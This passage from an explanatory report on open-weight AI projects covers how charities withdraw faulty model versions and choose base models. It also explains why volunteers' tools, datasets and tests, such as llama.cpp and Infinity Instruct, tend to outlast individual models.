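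The group also needs a plan for withdrawing faulty versions. Deleting the files protects new users, but it breaks software that downloads them automatically and makes the fault harder to study. A warning on the model card avoids both problems, but people who already have a copy may never see it. If the model gives a wrong appeal deadline, the charities should post a warning, publish a corrected version under a new version number, and email known users and makers of derivatives. If it reveals tenants' personal details, the charities should delete the files at once. Some copies will probably survive, just as Llama 3 users who were refused access found versions that others had re-uploaded.

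The charities also have to decide when to move to a new base model. They could train a trial version on a new base each year and switch only if it passes their usual tests. AI Singapore has used Gemma because it handles Southeast Asian languages better and Llama because it works with more existing software. Using two bases makes a project less dependent on one developer but roughly doubles the testing.

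### Where a volunteer's effort lasts

Tools, datasets and tests often stay useful longer than a model does because people can reuse them with the next model. Thailand's Typhoon project, for example, has built on Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and the team can test every version on the same Thai exam questions.

Datasets can also spread quickly. Three months after the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its Infinity Instruct dataset, outside developers had used it to train more than 130 models, according to the academy's interviewee.

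Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls that Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 to run one of Meta's first Llama models on a MacBook. People still use the program, although most builders have moved on from Llama. Gerganov's team has now joined Hugging Face, which has promised to support the community around the software (*GGML and llama.cpp join HF*, 2026). The move gives the maintainers an employer, but many projects need llama.cpp, and it now depends more on one company.

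More help with tools would still be useful. Lee and colleagues quote a llama.cpp developer who called the project "chronically understaffed" and said that too much effort went into training models. In March 2026, Gerganov explained that local models often work badly with coding agents because the software between the user and the model is fragile and comes from many developers (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fixing a fault in that software may improve dozens of models at once.

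Not every tool or dataset lasts. Norway's national library published its code for training Whisper, but its interviewee thought only two to four people had built on it, partly because the library lacked the resources to adapt it for general use. Tests also become less useful as models master them or are trained on the questions. Neither study compared how long tools and models survive, and successes such as llama.cpp are easier to remember than abandoned programs.

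Still, a volunteer with limited time should usually improve something that works with many models. A Swahili speaker who writes 400 test questions can reuse them on every new release, while a Swahili fine-tune will need retraining when the base model changes. People who don't program can correct training examples, check translations or report faults clearly. An Ai2 developer recalled that PyTorch's maintainers fixed a fault about 48 hours after another team described it publicly.

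Training another model makes more sense when people need it now and nobody else is making it. The volunteer should then publish the data, training script and tests with the weights, so that the next person can repeat the work on a newer base model.
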